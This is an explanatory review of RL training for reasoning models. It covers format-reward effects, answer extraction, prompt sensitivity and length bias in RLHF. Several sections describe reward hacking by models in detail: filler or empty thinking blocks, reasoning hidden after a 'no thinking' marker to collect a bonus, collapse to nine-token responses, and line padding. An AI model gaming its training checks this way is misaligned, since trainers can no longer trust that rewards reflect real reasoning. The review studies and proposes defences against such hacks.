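This doesn't contradict the early gains Xin and colleagues got from rewarding format alone. Lyu's measure counts a move from words to a box as a change in format, but it counts the improvement from stating an answer where there was none before as a gain in answers. In a pilot with another prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave no readable answer in 45% of its MMLU responses, compared with 24% for its trained version. The trained model scored 12.4 points higher with the fixed extractor, but accuracy among readable responses barely changed, from 55.8% to 56.7%. The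 format share in the pilot was only 31%, although much of the rest came from learning to state an answer at all.

The format share was also close to zero for Qwen2.5-32B, a larger base model, and its DAPO-trained version, at 2.1% (interval −18.5% to 19.9%). When the prompt asked for a box, the base model already used one in 99.2% of its responses, so training had little formatting left to fix. Before generating these responses, Lyu declared that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. One pair can't establish that model size explains the low share, because this pair also differs from the others in its training recipe and the laboratory that trained it.

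Training can also make a model write answers in a format that an extractor can't read. In a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, measured accuracy after reinforcement learning fell 19 points with the fixed extractor, did not change with the box-only MATH extractor, and rose 5 points with Open-Reasoner-Zero's extractor. Among the responses that the fixed extractor could read, the trained model was slightly more accurate than the base model.

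### Prompt templates

A second extractor can recover an answer that the first one missed, but it can't recover an answer that the prompt kept the model from writing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested untrained Qwen2.5-Math models with several prompts. The R1 template asks for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's tagged layout, and the Qwen template asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. With no template, the model receives only the question. The averages are percentages over five mathematics tests:

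| Prompt | 1.5B model, average | 7B model, average | 7B model, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 | 50.6 |
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 | 69.0 |

Removing the Qwen template raises the 7B model's score from 26.5% to 38.2% without any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data included questions joined directly to their answers, so a bare question would be the prompt that most resembles that data. They could not confirm this because they did not have access to the data.

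Liu and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with each template and with none. With a suitable set of training problems, all three versions reached about 40%. Because their starting scores differed, reinforcement learning added about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen template and 7 with none. Liu and colleagues conclude that an unsuitable template destroys ability that training then rebuilds.

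*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that adding a passage of meaningless placeholder text to the question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. The placeholder text also beat the prompts from *SimpleRL-Zoo* and from Hochlehnert and colleagues. A better score from a new prompt, like a better score from training, is weak evidence about how well a model understands the task.

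### The audit of starting scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores for untrained models in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with official figures from Qwen or the standardised tests of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported substantially lower scores for the untrained models than these sources did. In several cases, even the trained model scored below the official or standardised figure for the untrained one. Chandak and colleagues point to answer formats, parsing, sampling temperature, token limits and the lack of worked examples as likely causes.

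The audit's weakness is that it compares scores from different evaluations. It did not run the trained models under the better settings, which might have raised their scores too. If better settings added 15 points both before and after training, the gain would be unchanged. In the template experiment of Liu and colleagues, a better prompt raised the starting score much more than the final one, which suggests that the two scores often won't rise equally. But that experiment used only one small model.

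One audited paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Liu and colleagues measured 61.8% for the same untrained model without a template. From that starting point, the gain would be about 12 points instead of 38. Wang and colleagues themselves attribute a large part of the improvement, including that from training on the full dataset, to correcting the model's format.

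Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 without a template. With the same adjustment, training with coin-toss rewards left it less than two points above that score, while training on true answers left it nearly ten points above. These comparisons are also only approximate because they use results from different evaluation set-ups.

Shao and colleagues come closest to replying in their follow-up post on prompts. They accept that sensitivity to prompts makes absolute scores hard to compare between papers, but state that the findings of Spurious Rewards hold across several prompts. That answers the worry that the effect depends on one badly chosen prompt, but doesn't show whether random rewards achieve more than a good prompt would.

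*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), another of the audited papers, compares its method, which rewards a model for being confident in its own response, with a reward for format alone. The confidence reward did better in 25 of 30 combinations of model and test. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2024, the score rose from 11.0% to 15.6% with the format reward and to 27.0% with the confidence reward.

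Comparing the confidence reward with a format reward gives better evidence than comparing it with the untrained model, but most of the runs trained on the test questions, without their answers. GSM8K was the only test with a separate training set, and the format reward did slightly better than the confidence reward on it for three of the six models. In some cases, format also explained much of the gain. On the science test GPQA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gained 17.5 points from the confidence reward and 11.5 from the format reward.

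Many of these disputes would be easy to settle, without another training run, if researchers published the responses behind their scores. Chandak and colleagues ask them to release the trained models too. Lyu recommends naming the extractor, reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's responses, and scoring the same responses with a second extractor.

### Is putting the answer in the right place a useful skill?

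For someone building software around a model, a change in answer format is often a real gain. *InftyThink+* (2026) describes a system that reasons in rounds. After each round, a program separates the model's output into reasoning and a summary, then uses the summary to write the next prompt. If the format is wrong, the program can't continue and the task fails. Correct formatting is therefore part of the task in this system, and the task reward already enforces it.

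Learning the answer format distorts measurements of whether training improved mathematical reasoning. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K to write its answer after four hash marks. Measured accuracy rose from 11.1% to 75.4% with a strict extractor that reads only the answer after the marks, but by only 4.6 points with a lenient one that falls back on the last number in the response. Human annotators checked a sample and put the gain in correct answers at roughly 2 to 5 points, although the sample was too small to rule out no gain or even a loss.

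Chang and colleagues then removed the hash-mark requirement from the reward but kept the requirement for a correct answer. The average gain under the strict extractor fell from 62.7 points to 7.3. This experiment gives more direct evidence than comparing extractors, because it changes what the training rewards. Adding one worked example to the prompt also recovered much of the lost score without any training, raising the model from 11.1% to 55.5%.

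The training can make a model less likely to follow a user's request for a different format. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put its answer after four hash marks in 95% of responses when asked to. Chang and colleagues trained it in five separate runs with a reward that required boxed answers, then asked for hash marks again. In four of the runs, compliance fell to between 21% and 60%, and nearly all the noncompliant responses used a box instead. In the fifth run, compliance rose to 98%. Rewording the request did not remove the problem.

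Training a model on one answer format does not always make it worse at using others. An OLMo 2 model already followed JSON and XML, two common data formats, more than 97% of the time, and training it on one had almost no effect on its use of the other. A trainer can check for this problem by asking the trained model for a format that the reward did not use.

Even a response in the requested format can give the software the wrong value. Chang and colleagues used MATH-500 to test a model trained to write its answer after hash marks, and the model often boxed an answer as well. In 67 of 500 responses, the boxed answer was correct but the value after the hash marks was wrong. In one, the model derived and boxed −50 but wrote 50 after the hash marks.

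## How do models pass a format check without reasoning?

Many format rewards require a readable answer and a thinking block, the tagged part of the response in which the model is supposed to reason. A program can check that the tags are present and in the right order, but it cannot easily check that the text between them is reasoning. Models trained with these rewards have left the block empty, filled it with stock phrases, or closed it immediately and then reasoned at length outside it. How much reward a model gets from these shortcuts depends mostly on how often it can answer correctly without reasoning.

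### Seven hacks on logic puzzles

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on knights-and-knaves puzzles. Each person in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would then be true, which is impossible. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. A program generates the puzzles and ensures that each has exactly one solution, so answers are easy to check.

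The prompt told the model to reason inside think tags and then state each person's identity inside answer tags. Xie and colleagues kept seeing unwanted behaviour under early versions of the format reward, so they tightened the rules. Because they describe the rules together, the pairing in this table is inferred from what each rule forbids.

| Behaviour | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Skipping the thinking block | Each tag must appear exactly once, in the right order |
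| Putting the reasoning inside the answer tags | The thinking block must contain genuine reasoning |
| Guessing repeatedly without proper reasoning | The thinking block must contain genuine reasoning |
| Adding irrelevant text to the answer | The conclusion must be easy to extract and read |
| Giving a correct answer in a form the extractor can't read | The conclusion must be easy to extract and read |
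| Going back to thinking after giving an answer | Each tag must appear exactly once, in the right order |
| Repeating the question, or writing filler such as "thinking process here" | The thinking block must contain genuine reasoning |

A model can pass a format check by putting a filler phrase between the reasoning tags. The phrase probably comes from the prompt, which uses the words "reasoning process here" to illustrate the layout. Copying the illustration satisfies any rule that only checks whether the block contains text. A correct answer that the extractor can't read is a mistake rather than a hack, because it loses reward.

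A program can check the tag rules exactly by counting the tags and checking their order. Genuine reasoning is much harder to define, and Xie and colleagues don't explain how they test for it. A rule can ban the words "thinking process here", but the model could then produce different filler. Xie and colleagues monitored the outputs, revised the rules as problems appeared, and called the final reward "nearly unhackable", but this process catches only the hacks that people notice. They also don't report how accuracy differed between the early and final rules.

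### What a blind guess is worth

The final reward in *Logic-RL* is the sum of a format score and an answer score. The format score is 1 for a well-formed response and −1 for a malformed one. The answer score is 2 for a fully correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one, and −2 for one that is missing or unreadable. A correct, well-formed response therefore gets 3, a wrong but well-formed one gets −0.5, and a malformed one with no readable answer gets −3.

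A puzzle with three people has eight possible answers, so a blind guess is right one time in eight. If the guess is well formed, its expected reward is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{8}(2) + \tfrac{7}{8}(-1.5) = -0.0625.$$

A well-formed response that is right with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $3.5p - 0.5$. The table compares a blind guess with a well-formed response that is right as often as the model was before training.

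| People in puzzle | Chance that a guess is right | Expected reward of a guess | Accuracy before training | Expected reward at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | −0.06 | 40% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 3.1% | −0.39 | 11% | −0.12 |
| 7 | 0.8% | −0.47 | 2% | −0.43 |

Fixing only the layout of a malformed response to a three-person puzzle can add almost 3 points to its score, while gaining another 3 requires solving the puzzle. Format should therefore improve first. A correctly formatted guess still has a negative score, but this makes no difference because training compares each response with a baseline.

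A model loses the least reward by skipping the reasoning on the hardest puzzles. The starting model's reasoning was worth about 0.96 more reward than a guess on puzzles with three people, but only 0.04 more on puzzles with seven. If all the puzzles had involved seven people, the reward would at first have barely favoured reasoning over guessing. Xie and colleagues mixed puzzles of three to seven people, so some of the puzzles rewarded reasoning from the start.

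This arithmetic predicts the order of learning, but training need not end with guessing, because each ten-point rise in accuracy adds 0.35 to the expected reward. The trained model solved 99% of three-person puzzles and 80% of seven-person ones. It also solved 67% of eight-person puzzles, a size it had not trained on, where a guess is right 0.4% of the time. Guessing can't explain these results, but they don't prove that the text in the thinking block led to the answers, because a model may do part of the work without writing it down.

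### Thinking after a "no thinking" marker

Some models can either think first or answer directly, and trainers want them to think only when the problem requires it. A common method is to give a bonus for correct direct answers. The scorer identifies a direct answer by a marker at the start of the response, which allows a different hack.

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a set-up in which the prompt ends with the tag that opens the thinking block. If the response begins by closing the block, the scorer treats it as a direct answer. A direct answer gets 2 if correct and −1 if wrong, while an answer with thinking gets 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

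Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it thinks and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Thinking openly has an expected reward of 0.8, and answering directly has one of 0.5. If the model closes the thinking block immediately and then thinks outside it, it keeps the 80% accuracy and also gets the bonus, which raises the expected reward to 1.4. Under these rewards, the hack beats open thinking whenever thinking gives the right answer more than half the time.

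Gan and colleagues give an example from AutoThink, an earlier model of this type. The model closes the thinking block with its first token, works through the problem using words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then closes the block again and gives the right answer. After AutoThink's first training stage, its supposedly direct answers to AIME 2024 problems averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for responses labelled as thinking.

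One remedy is to limit the length of direct answers, but a single limit doesn't suit every problem. On a simple continued fraction, the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model used 1,342 tokens for thinking and 479 for writing up the solution. A 2,000-token limit would let that whole response pass as a direct answer, while a much lower limit might reject genuine direct answers to harder problems.

Gan and colleagues instead set a length limit for each problem. When the model uses thinking, it writes up the solution after the thinking block, and a direct answer should be about as long as that write-up. The limit is twice the average length of the model's write-ups for the same problem, or 1,000 tokens if none of its responses used thinking. A direct answer over the limit gets −2, even if it is correct. For the continued fraction, a 479-token write-up would give a limit of 958 tokens, and the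 trained model's direct answer took 579.

To test the limit, they trained the model with and without it and counted how many direct answers contained words associated with thinking:

| Training step | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 300 | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 5.1% |

The hack was rare early in training and nearly universal by step 500, so a trainer who checked only early outputs would have missed it. Counting words like "wait" is an imperfect test for reasoning, because a model can reason without them. But direct answers averaged 837 tokens across five mathematics tests under the new method, compared with 5,876 for AutoThink's first stage, which leaves much less room for hidden reasoning.

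Average accuracy on the five tests rose from 37.0% to 41.0%, and average length fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893. Much of this reduction came from shorter thinking rather than direct answers. The model answered directly on only 1.7% of AIME 2024 attempts and 29.4% of AMC 2023 attempts, and its responses with thinking averaged 6,736 tokens.

Supervised training can also keep direct answers short. Thinkless, another model in the comparison, learned the two modes from about 2 million examples before reinforcement learning, and its direct answers averaged 402 tokens. It had the lowest rate of hacking, but it answered directly in at most 5% of attempts on any test, and the extra training stage took a lot of compute.

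*Video-FLAIR* (2026) sets fixed word limits for its direct and concise modes, but none for its deep-thinking mode. A response gets −2 if its format is invalid or it uses a mode other than the one assigned. Otherwise it gets 0.5 minus a penalty that grows with the number of words over the limit. The limit for direct answers is 120 words, so a thinking block of 240 words reduces the reward to 0. The count covers only the thinking block, so this reward alone would not penalise a model for moving its reasoning into the answer block, one of the hacks that Xie and colleagues observed.

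### The nine-token response

Guessing earns much more reward when there are only two possible answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas had scored better on a given benchmark. They wanted the model to explain its prediction as well as get it right.

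The reward was 3 for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one. Two format checks, one for the think tags and one for the word "Answer:" before the prediction, each added 0.5 if passed and subtracted 0.5 if failed. A well-formed response that is right with probability $q$ therefore has an expected reward of $6q - 2$. Even if a coin toss decides the prediction, the response earns 1 on average, and the content of the thinking block affects the reward only if it makes the prediction more accurate.

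Shortly before step 24,000, responses became much longer and rewards dropped sharply. The average length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while rewards recovered to about their earlier level. The model was writing only enough to earn the format reward and give a prediction. Truncation may have contributed to the drop in length, because responses that hit the 3,600-token limit would often have lacked an answer, a risk that very short responses avoid.

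Mule and colleagues then penalised responses shorter than 600 characters and increased the KL penalty. The model responded by repeating three or four sentences before its prediction. Length was another surface feature of reasoning that the model could produce without reasoning.

Reinforcement learning worked better when the model was first fine-tuned on 170 pairs of ideas with explanations taken from research papers. With DAPO, the model then wrote coherent explanations throughout training, and they didn't collapse to nine tokens. With another variant of GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, the explanations shrank and often became superficial. Some favoured an idea because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

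The nine-token response is a complete failure if the training was meant to produce readable explanations, but not if it was meant only to produce accurate predictions. The model trained without example explanations scored 72.7% on the main test, compared with 71.4% for the one that wrote coherent explanations. A third model, which Mule and colleagues had fine-tuned to output only the prediction, scored 77.1%. (A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the same idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.) Explanations didn't improve accuracy on this test, so a reward based on accuracy did not encourage the model to keep them.

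### A reward for lines of thinking

A program can also count features that usually accompany reasoning. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 candidate reward functions. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with each one for 500 steps and ranked the results on GSM8K. Every run also included the same three basic rewards, two for format and one for correctness.

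The best candidate simply counts the non-empty lines in the thinking block. It gives one point per line, up to three, and subtracts a point if the block is missing. With this reward, accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 43.8% for the basic rewards alone.

The incentive to fake reasoning is large. The basic format rewards give up to 5 points for correct tags, and three lines of any text add 3 more. A well-formed response with three meaningless lines and a wrong answer therefore gets 6.5 points after a 1.5-point deduction, while a correct response gets 11.

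Ahmadi and colleagues checked whether the model was padding its responses with extra lines. It wrote 6.13 lines on average, about twice as many as it needed for the full reward. Correct responses had more lines than wrong ones (6.47 against 5.51), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support simple line-padding, but accept that the model could have found subtler hacks.

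The arithmetic is stronger evidence than the difference in line counts, because empty filler would not contain calculations. Correct responses would have been longer than incorrect ones by the same amount even if the model had added two useless lines to every response. A better test would have compared the trained model's lines with those of a model trained on the basic rewards alone.

Some of the accuracy gain may also come from formatting, because the main score counts only answers inside the correct tags. A model trained with three of the discovered rewards scored 58.5% on this measure, but 67.7% when a more lenient extractor also read answers elsewhere in the response. Ahmadi and colleagues don't give a lenient score for the run with only the basic rewards, so it's unclear how much of the 21-point gain came from better arithmetic.

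Other candidate rewards damaged the model even though the correctness reward remained. One subtracted a point if the correct answer appeared in the thinking block and added a point otherwise, to stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning. The model learned to avoid the correct number while reasoning and then guessed, and its accuracy fell to 5.5%. Another gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of thinking. The model trained with it wrote an almost empty thinking block followed by an arbitrary number. The extractor could read 99.3% of its answers, but only 3% were correct.

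### Is a separate format reward needed?

The usual argument for a format reward is that a program must find an answer to score it. A format reward can also enforce things that a correctness reward doesn't measure, such as ending the response. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, compares two format checks. When the check required only a thinking block, the model added endless garbled text after its answer, and responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The developers then gave credit only to responses that ended properly after the final closing tag. This removed the problem, and they kept the stricter check throughout training.

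A strict format check can also harm training. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes a reward that allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, to prevent trailing gibberish. It caused training to collapse early and substantially reduced performance. An ordinary closing sentence can exceed 70 characters, so this rule would reject many good responses even if they end properly. The researchers found that simple format rewards added to the correctness reward often worked best.

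A strict format can also conflict with a model's useful behaviour. Xie and colleagues considered training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it kept writing Python code that broke their format, even after they penalised some of the formatting that came with the code. Shao and colleagues found that this model was much more accurate on MATH-500 when it wrote code. *SimpleRL-Zoo* raises a similar concern that strict formats can hinder exploration, especially in base models that struggle to follow them at first. Its developers rewarded only correctness and gave weaker models simpler prompts that asked only for step-by-step reasoning.

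A prompt and a correctness reward may be enough without a separate format reward. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) rewards an answer only if it appears inside answer tags and matches the reference. With a suitable prompt, the base model often used the tags before any training, and it quickly learned to use them reliably. In preliminary experiments, the developers found more complicated rewards unnecessary and potentially open to hacking.

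*InftyThink+* also has no separate format reward, because its multi-round system fails the task when the format breaks. However, the model first learned the format through supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show that a correctness reward could have taught such an elaborate format from scratch.

*STVG-R1* (2026) compared training with and without the format reward on a task that involves locating objects in videos, and found nearly identical curves. The starting model, Qwen2.5-VL, already supported the required tags, so it had little to learn from the reward. The result might be different for a model that rarely used those tags.

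Trainers who keep a format reward also have to decide how to weight it against correctness. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the two equal weight, while *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and format 0.1. The smaller weight ensures that a correct answer without the tags scores higher than a wrong answer with them. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the size of the format weight makes no difference under standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 0.1 and 0 then produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. On problems the model can't yet solve, even a small format reward therefore provides the entire training signal.

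*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in reinforcement learning, recommends multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them. A wrong answer then gets nothing for good formatting. In the coin example, response B, which boxes the wrong answer, would score 0 instead of 1, and only response A would get any reward.

If the format reward is multiplied by the correctness reward and no response in a group is correct, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group, not even the format. This is more likely on hard problems. Multiplication also adds little when the extractor already requires the right format. It would not have prevented the nine-token responses, because they had the required tags and often the right answer.

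## Does preference training mostly teach models to write more?

Trainers choose format rewards deliberately, but RLHF can reward length without anyone intending it. If the responses people prefer tend to be slightly longer, the reward model can learn to reward length itself. In a 2023 study of 7-billion-parameter models, longer responses accounted for most of the reward gained on two of three datasets. Developers have since changed how they train reward models and compare policies, and some recent reward models score long answers too low.

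### From a small tilt to a longer policy

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with preferences measured by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both responses, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse. For each dataset, they trained a reward model based on Llama-7B, then used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to train a policy that had already learned from example responses.

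| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The correlations come from sets of eight responses to the same prompt, so they don't arise just because some questions need longer answers.

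A simple calculation shows how a weak preference in the data can produce a strong correlation. Reward models usually assume that the probability of people preferring response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Suppose a reward model learned nothing from WebGPT except which response is longer. To match the data, in which the longer response is preferred 55.7% of the time, it would score the longer response higher by log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. That lead is small, but the longer response would have it in every pair. The strength of the preference for longer responses in the data determines how much reward the model gives for length, while the correlation between length and reward also depends on how much else the model has learned.

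This helps explain why WebGPT has the smallest tilt but the strongest correlation. Its reward model was only about 6 points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer response, compared with 10 points for Stack and 17 for RLCD.

Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs it stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. The preferred response was usually the longer one in pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong. A fairly small set of easy pairs may therefore have taught the model to rely on length.

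When longer responses score higher, PPO makes them more likely. The policy can write more on almost any prompt, but it may lack the knowledge to answer more accurately. As explained earlier, the KL penalty only weakly discourages padding.

PPO does not lengthen responses under every reward. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO did not make responses longer. A refusal is often both short and harmless. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, did lengthen responses, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

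### How much of the reward gain comes from length?

To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bucket. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of responses:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar{r}_b^{\text{ after}} - \bar{r}_b^{\text{ before}}\right)$$

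Here $n_b$ is the number of responses from both models in bucket $b$, $N$ is the total number of responses, and $\bar{r}_b$ is the average reward in the bucket.

Suppose that 80 of 100 responses are short before training, with an average reward of 0.2, and the other 20 are long, with an average of 1.0. After training, 20 are short and average 0.3, while 80 are long and average 1.1. The overall average rises from 0.36 to 0.94, a gain of 0.58, but the average within each length bucket rises by only 0.1. This non-length gain is 17% of the total, and the rest comes from the shift towards long responses.

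In the experiments, the non-length share was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure may be high partly because responses there were already close to the token limit and had little room to get longer.

The 2% for WebGPT is less certain than it looks, because responses grew so much that few length buckets contained many responses from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The non-length share was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so length still accounted for most of the reward gain on the first two.

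### Training on length alone

The next experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what a response says:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest at a target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A 100-token response to a WebGPT question gets a reward of 0.64 regardless of its content.

Singhal and colleagues compared the resulting policies with the starting model using AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. The table gives win rates on 500 prompts per dataset, where 50% means no improvement, with average length in tokens in brackets.

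| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses, no further training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets. This result, like the coin-toss control for mathematics, shows that beating the starting model is weak evidence that a reward carries useful information.

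But length alone doesn't explain the annotators' choices, so training on length must have changed something else about the responses. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy wrote only 18 more tokens than the starting model and won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight responses added 41 tokens but won 48%.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive text is improbable under the starting model, so the penalty may have pushed the policy to reach the target length by adding description rather than repeating itself. Without the penalty, responses grew to 163 tokens on RLCD, against a target of 120, and to 167 on WebGPT, against a target of 156. Neither win rate was significantly above 50%. On Stack, the penalty made little difference, and even picking the longest response worked almost as well as training.

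### Which interventions worked?

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO: strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling rewards using a running mean and standard deviation, subtracting a penalty for length, and replacing overlong responses with others from the same batch.

They also tried three changes to the reward model's training data:

- Balancing discards pairs until longer and shorter responses are preferred equally often at each difference in length.
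- Mismatched pairs teach the model to score even a poor answer to the right question above a good answer to a different question.
- Confidence filtering keeps only the pairs about which an earlier reward model was unsure.

The win rates below are against standard PPO, so 50% means equally good. A dash means failed training or no reported result.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
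| None (standard PPO) | 50% (230) | 50% (257) | 50% (94) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Rescaled rewards | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Length penalty | – | – | 44% (72) |
| Overlong responses replaced | 48% (127) | – | – |
| Balanced pairs | – | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| Mismatched pairs | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |
| Confidence filtering | 44% (141) | 44% (244) | 50% (97) |

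On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average response from 230 tokens under standard PPO to 128, with no significant loss in win rate as judged by simulated annotators. The extra length therefore added little to standard PPO's win rate.

Balancing worked most clearly on Stack, where the policy wrote less than the starting model and still beat standard PPO. But on WebGPT it reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD it hardly changed the correlation between reward and length, which fell from 0.67 to 0.62. This may be because the reward model had learned to reward something like detail, which takes more words even when length itself doesn't predict the label.

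Using mismatched pairs was the only intervention that weakened the correlation between length and reward on all three datasets without reducing the reward model's accuracy. On WebGPT, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.35. But the policies still wrote more than the starting model, and no intervention worked well everywhere.

### Could the longer answers be better?

A longer answer may contain more useful information. One WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, but it also added several sentences about the other options that did little for the reader.

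Some later work supports this objection. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises an analysis that divides a response's appeal into the amount of information it contains and qualities unrelated to length. The analysis attributes the success of longer responses mainly to their extra information. But the paper also cites evidence that GPT-4, used as a judge, favours long answers even when they are wrong.

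How much length helps also depends on the task. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained models to summarise posts with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, summaries grew from 51 tokens to 220, and their win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 42%, compared with 58% with the penalty. Summaries are supposed to be short, so the extra length was clearly harmful here.

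Simulated annotators can't settle the question if they share the reward model's bias, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. Shen and colleagues collected human judgements, which are better evidence. They trained one policy with an ordinary reward model and another with one corrected for length. On one dataset, the second policy's responses were about 15% shorter, and human judges gave them a 57.5% win rate against the first policy's. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people didn't want at least some of the extra length.

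Another approach is to correct the judge's results statistically. AlpacaEval, a test in which a model such as GPT-4 compares responses, now has a length-controlled version. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) describes the correction as a simple regression. It estimates how much the difference in length affects the judge's choices, then predicts what the win rate would be if the responses were equally long.

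Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, report raw and length-controlled win rates for policies based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. After Direct Preference Optimization with labels from an ordinary reward model, the Qwen policy won 61.7% of comparisons with its starting model. Length control reduced this to 58.6%. For Gemma, it reduced the win rate from 59.8% to 57.4%. In these experiments, most of the advantage over the starting model remained after the correction.

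If longer responses win because they contain more information, the regression used for length control attributes some of that benefit to length and removes it. A length-controlled win rate is therefore a useful check on verbosity but not a pure measure of quality.

### Separating length from quality

Several methods try to remove the effect of length from the reward model. Shen and colleagues trained a main model with 7 billion parameters and a smaller one with 560 million together on the same preference data. They gave the small model a higher learning rate and added noise to its input. The noise obscured the meaning of the text, so the small model could learn little beyond simple features such as length. Training combined the two models' outputs, which put less pressure on the main model to learn those features too. Only the main model supplied rewards during PPO.

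ODIN, a 2024 method, uses one network with two output heads, one for length and one for quality. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, *Beyond Reward Hacking*, 2025).

Wang and colleagues propose a correction based on causal reasoning. Ideally, a reward model would give a response the same score if only its length changed. Pairs of responses that differ only in length are hard to produce, because shortening a response usually changes its content, so their method groups responses by length and penalises differences between the groups' reward distributions. Matching distributions are necessary for the ideal but don't guarantee it.

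In tests with Llama-3 8B, the corrected reward models generally gave higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. A stronger correction also moved shorter responses up the rankings. But making rewards independent of length overcorrects if longer responses really are better on average. One version reduces this problem by applying the correction separately to preferred and rejected responses, so the preferred ones can still be longer.

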